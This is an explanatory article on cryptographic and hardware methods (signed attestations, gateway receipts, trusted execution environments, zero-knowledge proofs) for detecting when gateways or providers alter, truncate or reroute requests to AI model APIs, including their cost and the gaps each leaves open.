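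The railway's original request has hash A, and the changed request has hash B. If the provider signs its responses and the gateway doesn't mention its changes, the provider signs B, because that is the request it received. The railway's software computes A, finds that it differs from B, and reports `request_mismatch`. The railway then knows that someone changed the request on its way to the provider, but not what changed, because nobody can turn a hash back into text.

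The gateway can instead disclose its changes in a signed receipt. The receipt names the gateway and lists A as the incoming request and B as the outgoing one. The provider includes the receipt in the final attestation, which lists A as the request commitment and B as the effective request commitment. Both commitments use the same formula, choice of fields and random number. If there are several gateways, the incoming hash in each receipt must match the outgoing hash in the previous one. If the railway trusts the gateway to make changes and all the signatures are valid, the result is `verified_complete`.

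Even then, the receipt doesn't contain the sentence about first-class tickets. If the gateway publishes its changes, the railway can apply them to its own copy of the request and check that the result's hash is B. Otherwise, the railway knows only that the gateway reported a change. A receipt for correcting an outdated field name would look much the same, apart from a label naming the gateway's policy. Guan acknowledges that a receipt doesn't show that a change was reasonable.

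Third, the gateway could sign nothing and remove the provider's attestation. The railway would then get an ordinary answer and no evidence about what happened to its request. AEX lets a client require an attestation, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error. A gateway can ignore this requirement, so the client's software has to reject any answer that arrives without the attestation.

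*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a similar system, in which the client treats a missing signature as a failure. The client's software gets the provider's public key and the list of routes that should carry signatures in advance, through a channel the gateway can't interfere with, such as directly from the provider's website. A malicious gateway then has to forward the genuine response or visibly refuse service.

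The client also has to decide whose signatures to trust. AEX lets each signer publish its keys at a standard address on its own website, and a dishonest reseller can do this as easily as OpenAI can. If the railway accepts the gateway as the only signer, the gateway can send the changed request to the model and sign A together with the answer, and every check will succeed even though the record is false.

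### Checking the answer too

The output hash helps explain incomplete responses. If the gateway lowered the output limit, the request hash doesn't match. If the gateway cut off a finished answer, the request hash matches but the output hash doesn't, and the software reports `tampered`.

Many APIs stream the answer in chunks while the model is still writing. AEX hashes each chunk together with its position in the stream, which gives $H_i$, and combines it with the hash of everything before it:

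$$\text{chain}_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i)$$

The first value in the chain comes from the request hashes, which ties the stream to one request. If a gateway removes, inserts or reorders a chunk, every later value changes. The server signs the final value, and the client treats a stream without that signature as cut off. The server can also sign checkpoints, so a client that loses its connection can still verify the part it received.

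Gateways can also sign receipts for changes to the answer, such as redacting a phone number. AEX doesn't allow checkpoints for a changed answer, because they would describe the original stream and not the one the client received.

### A prototype without a language model

Guan built a prototype with a gateway, two intermediate servers and a simulated provider, all on one machine. It passed all 60 automated tests, including tests with altered requests and cut-off streams. Guan then timed five successful scenarios, with 20 runs each. Checking the attestation took a median of 0.495 milliseconds in the simplest scenario and 0.952 milliseconds with two signed request changes. The streamed responses took about 243 milliseconds in total, but 240 of those were pauses that Guan had added.

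The cryptography should therefore add very little time to an answer that takes a model several seconds. The tests are weaker evidence about real use, because they didn't run a model, send messages over the internet or include an independent version of the software.

### Who would sign

AEX can expose a gateway's changes only if providers cooperate. They have some reason to, because customers may blame the model's maker when a reseller damages its answers. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in September 2026 and found that none issues a signed certificate linking each output to its input and model. It cites AEX as research on such certificates and estimates that the full version, backed by special hardware, needs roughly five to ten years of work. That estimate seems too long for AEX itself, which needs only ordinary software.

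According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning, so that when a client sends it back in a later request, the API can check that it is genuine. These signatures protect the provider against changes by the client, whereas the railway needs protection against changes by the provider. They still show that signing is practical for large APIs.

Luo and colleagues' work points to a practical difficulty with AEX. Honest gateways often reformat responses, which can cause false alarms if the signature covers the whole response. Canonical JSON prevents this when a gateway only reorders fields, but if the gateway reformats the text itself, AEX reports tampering unless the gateway signs a receipt. Luo and colleagues instead have the provider sign only the parts that a program acts on, such as the name and arguments of a tool call, so a gateway could still rewrite the prose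 a person reads. In their tests, the system rejected every altered response and none of 694 genuine ones, and it added about three milliseconds per call.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a gateway could also produce a false bill from valid receipts, by charging for one twice and leaving out another. In their system, TokenProv, the user first signs a policy that lists the permitted models and changes to requests and sets a spending limit. The gateway and the provider then both sign each handover, and an auditor compares those records with the bill.

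TokenProv also checks request changes more thoroughly than AEX. An AEX client learns that one request became another and who signed for the change. TokenProv's auditor applies a permitted rule to the original messages and checks that the result matches what the provider accepted. The version of TokenProv that relies on signed receipts from the provider added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

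### Hidden prompts and dishonest signers

AEX does not prove there is no hidden prompt, as Guan explicitly states. A provider can hash the railway's request when it arrives, sign the hash and then add a paragraph of its own instructions. The signed statement is still true, because it covers only the request the client could see. The effective request commitment doesn't solve this, because Guan defines it as covering the "publicly explainable" request. A provider could therefore leave confidential text out of it.

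AEX would therefore have missed some of the best-known changes by providers. OpenAI could have signed requests to GPT-4o mini correctly while adding its sentence about the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic could have done the same with the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, whichever method it used. Azure's servers could have signed a request with reasoning effort set to high and then ignored the setting, without anyone at Microsoft knowing the record was misleading.

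AEX is much better at detecting changes made by intermediaries. If a gateway dropped old messages or removed a temperature setting, the provider's signed hash would not match the client's, as long as the hash covered those fields. A reseller that secretly replaced GPT-5 with another model could not produce OpenAI's signature.

Signatures are weaker evidence when the signer has something to hide. *AIREP* (2026), a proposal for recording AI decisions, notes that a key holder can issue "a correctly signed false report". If a leaked document later showed that a provider had lied, clients could still use the signed statements as evidence. This only works if the statements were specific enough to be false, and AEX's narrow claim often wouldn't be.

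A more demanding record would contain a hash of the full token sequence that the model received. With an open-weight model, the client could compute the same hash from the public chat template and tokeniser, so any hidden text would cause a mismatch. The client couldn't do this with a closed model, but it could send the same canary prompt every day and check whether the hash changed. A dishonest provider could still sign a hash of the wrong sequence.

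Some newer proposals record even less about changes to a request. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, describes a small receipt that records whether a request was allowed or blocked. It has no option for a request that was rewritten and then allowed, and its hash covers the request as the caller sent it. The signer also chooses the timestamp, and a missing receipt can't be detected unless someone keeps a separate record.

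### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. When a program starts there, the hardware signs a hash of it, called a measurement. The client can compare this with the measurement of a program it trusts. The client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program, but no longer has to rely on the provider's claim about which program is running.

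A client can rule out some hidden prompts if the source code is public and the client can confirm that it produces the measured program. The client can then read the code to check whether the program adds text to requests. A provider that keeps its code secret can offer only a measurement of a program that nobody outside the company has read.

Even public code may not be enough, because a program can load a system prompt or a setting after it has started. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) makes this point about gateways, whose prices and permitted routes change more often than their code. In its design, each client sends a contract that lists the models and providers it accepts and the conditions under which the gateway may switch between them. A protected gateway applies the contract and signs a record of what it did. The client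 works out what request the gateway should have sent to the provider and compares the hashes, so the message about first-class tickets would cause a mismatch.

In tests on an ordinary computer, this added about 0.4 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time and reduced maximum requests per second by 21%. A version running in protected hardware at AWS completed 30 live requests to a model labelled GPT-5.5. But the provider remains outside the protected system, so the record doesn't show what happens to a request after the gateway passes it on.

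Running the model in protected hardware would close more of this gap. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a standard receipt for this. The receipt contains hashes of the model, request and response, and a link to the hardware's attestation. The draft warns that the hashed request may differ from what the model processed. Someone could therefore add text after the hash was computed, unless the client has checked the program that computes it. The receipt also doesn't cover graphics processors, which do most of the computing for large models, so a client has to verify those separately.

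Combining such checks along a chain of services is also unsolved. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), current hardware attestation mostly lets one party check one protected system. If the railway checks a gateway and the gateway checks a host, whether the railway can trust the host depends on what the gateway verified.

### One company that sells receipts

Phala, which sells access to models running in protected hardware, already offers a signed receipt for every response. According to Phala's *Receipt*, the receipt's event log can include a hash of the request the gateway received and another of the request it forwarded. These two hashes are similar to AEX's two request commitments. If Phala's gateway changed the railway's request, the hashes would differ, although a harmless conversion to another host's format could also make them differ. The receipt contains hashes, not prompt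 text, so the railway couldn't use it to see what had changed.

The client has to do a fair amount of work to benefit from the receipts. Phala's *Verify signature* warns that ordinary web clients don't check the gateway's attestation or the receipts. A developer who points an existing program at Phala without using its verification software gets receipts that the program won't check. The client also needs its own list of approved software versions, because a valid measurement doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the code. The receipt's statement about the host behind the gateway is only the gateway's unverified claim until the client checks the underlying evidence, which varies by host.

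None of the four large providers offers this for its model API. Ansari notes that Google and AWS rent out protected machines but don't extend the protection to requests sent to their hosted models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document any such service. Because Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support it, Ansari attributes the delay to product decisions, and thinks providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

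### Proving the computation itself

Verifiable inference replaces trust in the hardware with a mathematical proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts. A provider could publish a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash. With each answer, it could include a proof that this model produced the answer from a particular input. The client could then detect a replaced model without seeing the weights.

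The proof doesn't by itself rule out a hidden prompt, because it can still be valid when a secret part of the input contains extra instructions. Du and colleagues' design addresses this by requiring the model's input tokens to come from the accepted messages under registered rules for formatting and tokenising. A provider that wanted to add text would have to include it in those rules.

The main obstacle is the time and computing power that proofs require. Ansari estimates that proofs for the largest models would take orders of magnitude more of both than is practical for a commercial service, and found no such proofs at the four large providers. Cai and colleagues expect protected hardware to reduce performance less than proofs would, though it depends on specific infrastructure.

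With TokenProv, the provider commits to its evidence when it answers a request, and does the harder work of producing a proof only if there is an audit. In a test with eight calls and proofs of limited scope, postponing the proofs reduced the delay during the calls from 1.20 seconds to under nine milliseconds.

| Method | Program | Weights | Prompt and settings | Cost | Available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
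| AEX, signed by the provider | Not proved | Not proved | As the provider received them | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to check, in a simulation | Not from the four large providers |
| Protected gateway | The gateway's | Not proved | As the gateway sent them | 0.4 ms on slower responses, 21% lower peak capacity | From Phala |
| Protected model server | Yes, but the client has to know what it does | Only if the program checks them | Only if the client can check the code and everything loaded later | Less than proofs, but needs suitable chips | For some models through Phala |
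| Zero-knowledge proof | The computation covered by the proof | Yes | Only if the proof ties the full input to the request | Far too high for the largest models | Not from the four large providers |

The EU AI Act's computing threshold doesn't require a gateway to tell customers when it edits their prompts. The threshold applies to training a model, not to inference, which is running a trained model. Ansari explains that the Act presumes a systemic risk, and imposes additional obligations, when a developer uses more than $10^{25}$ operations to train a model. Ansari also cites Kontosis's criticism that the Act's rules for general-purpose models put duties on their developers but leave responsibility for harm during deployment largely unresolved.
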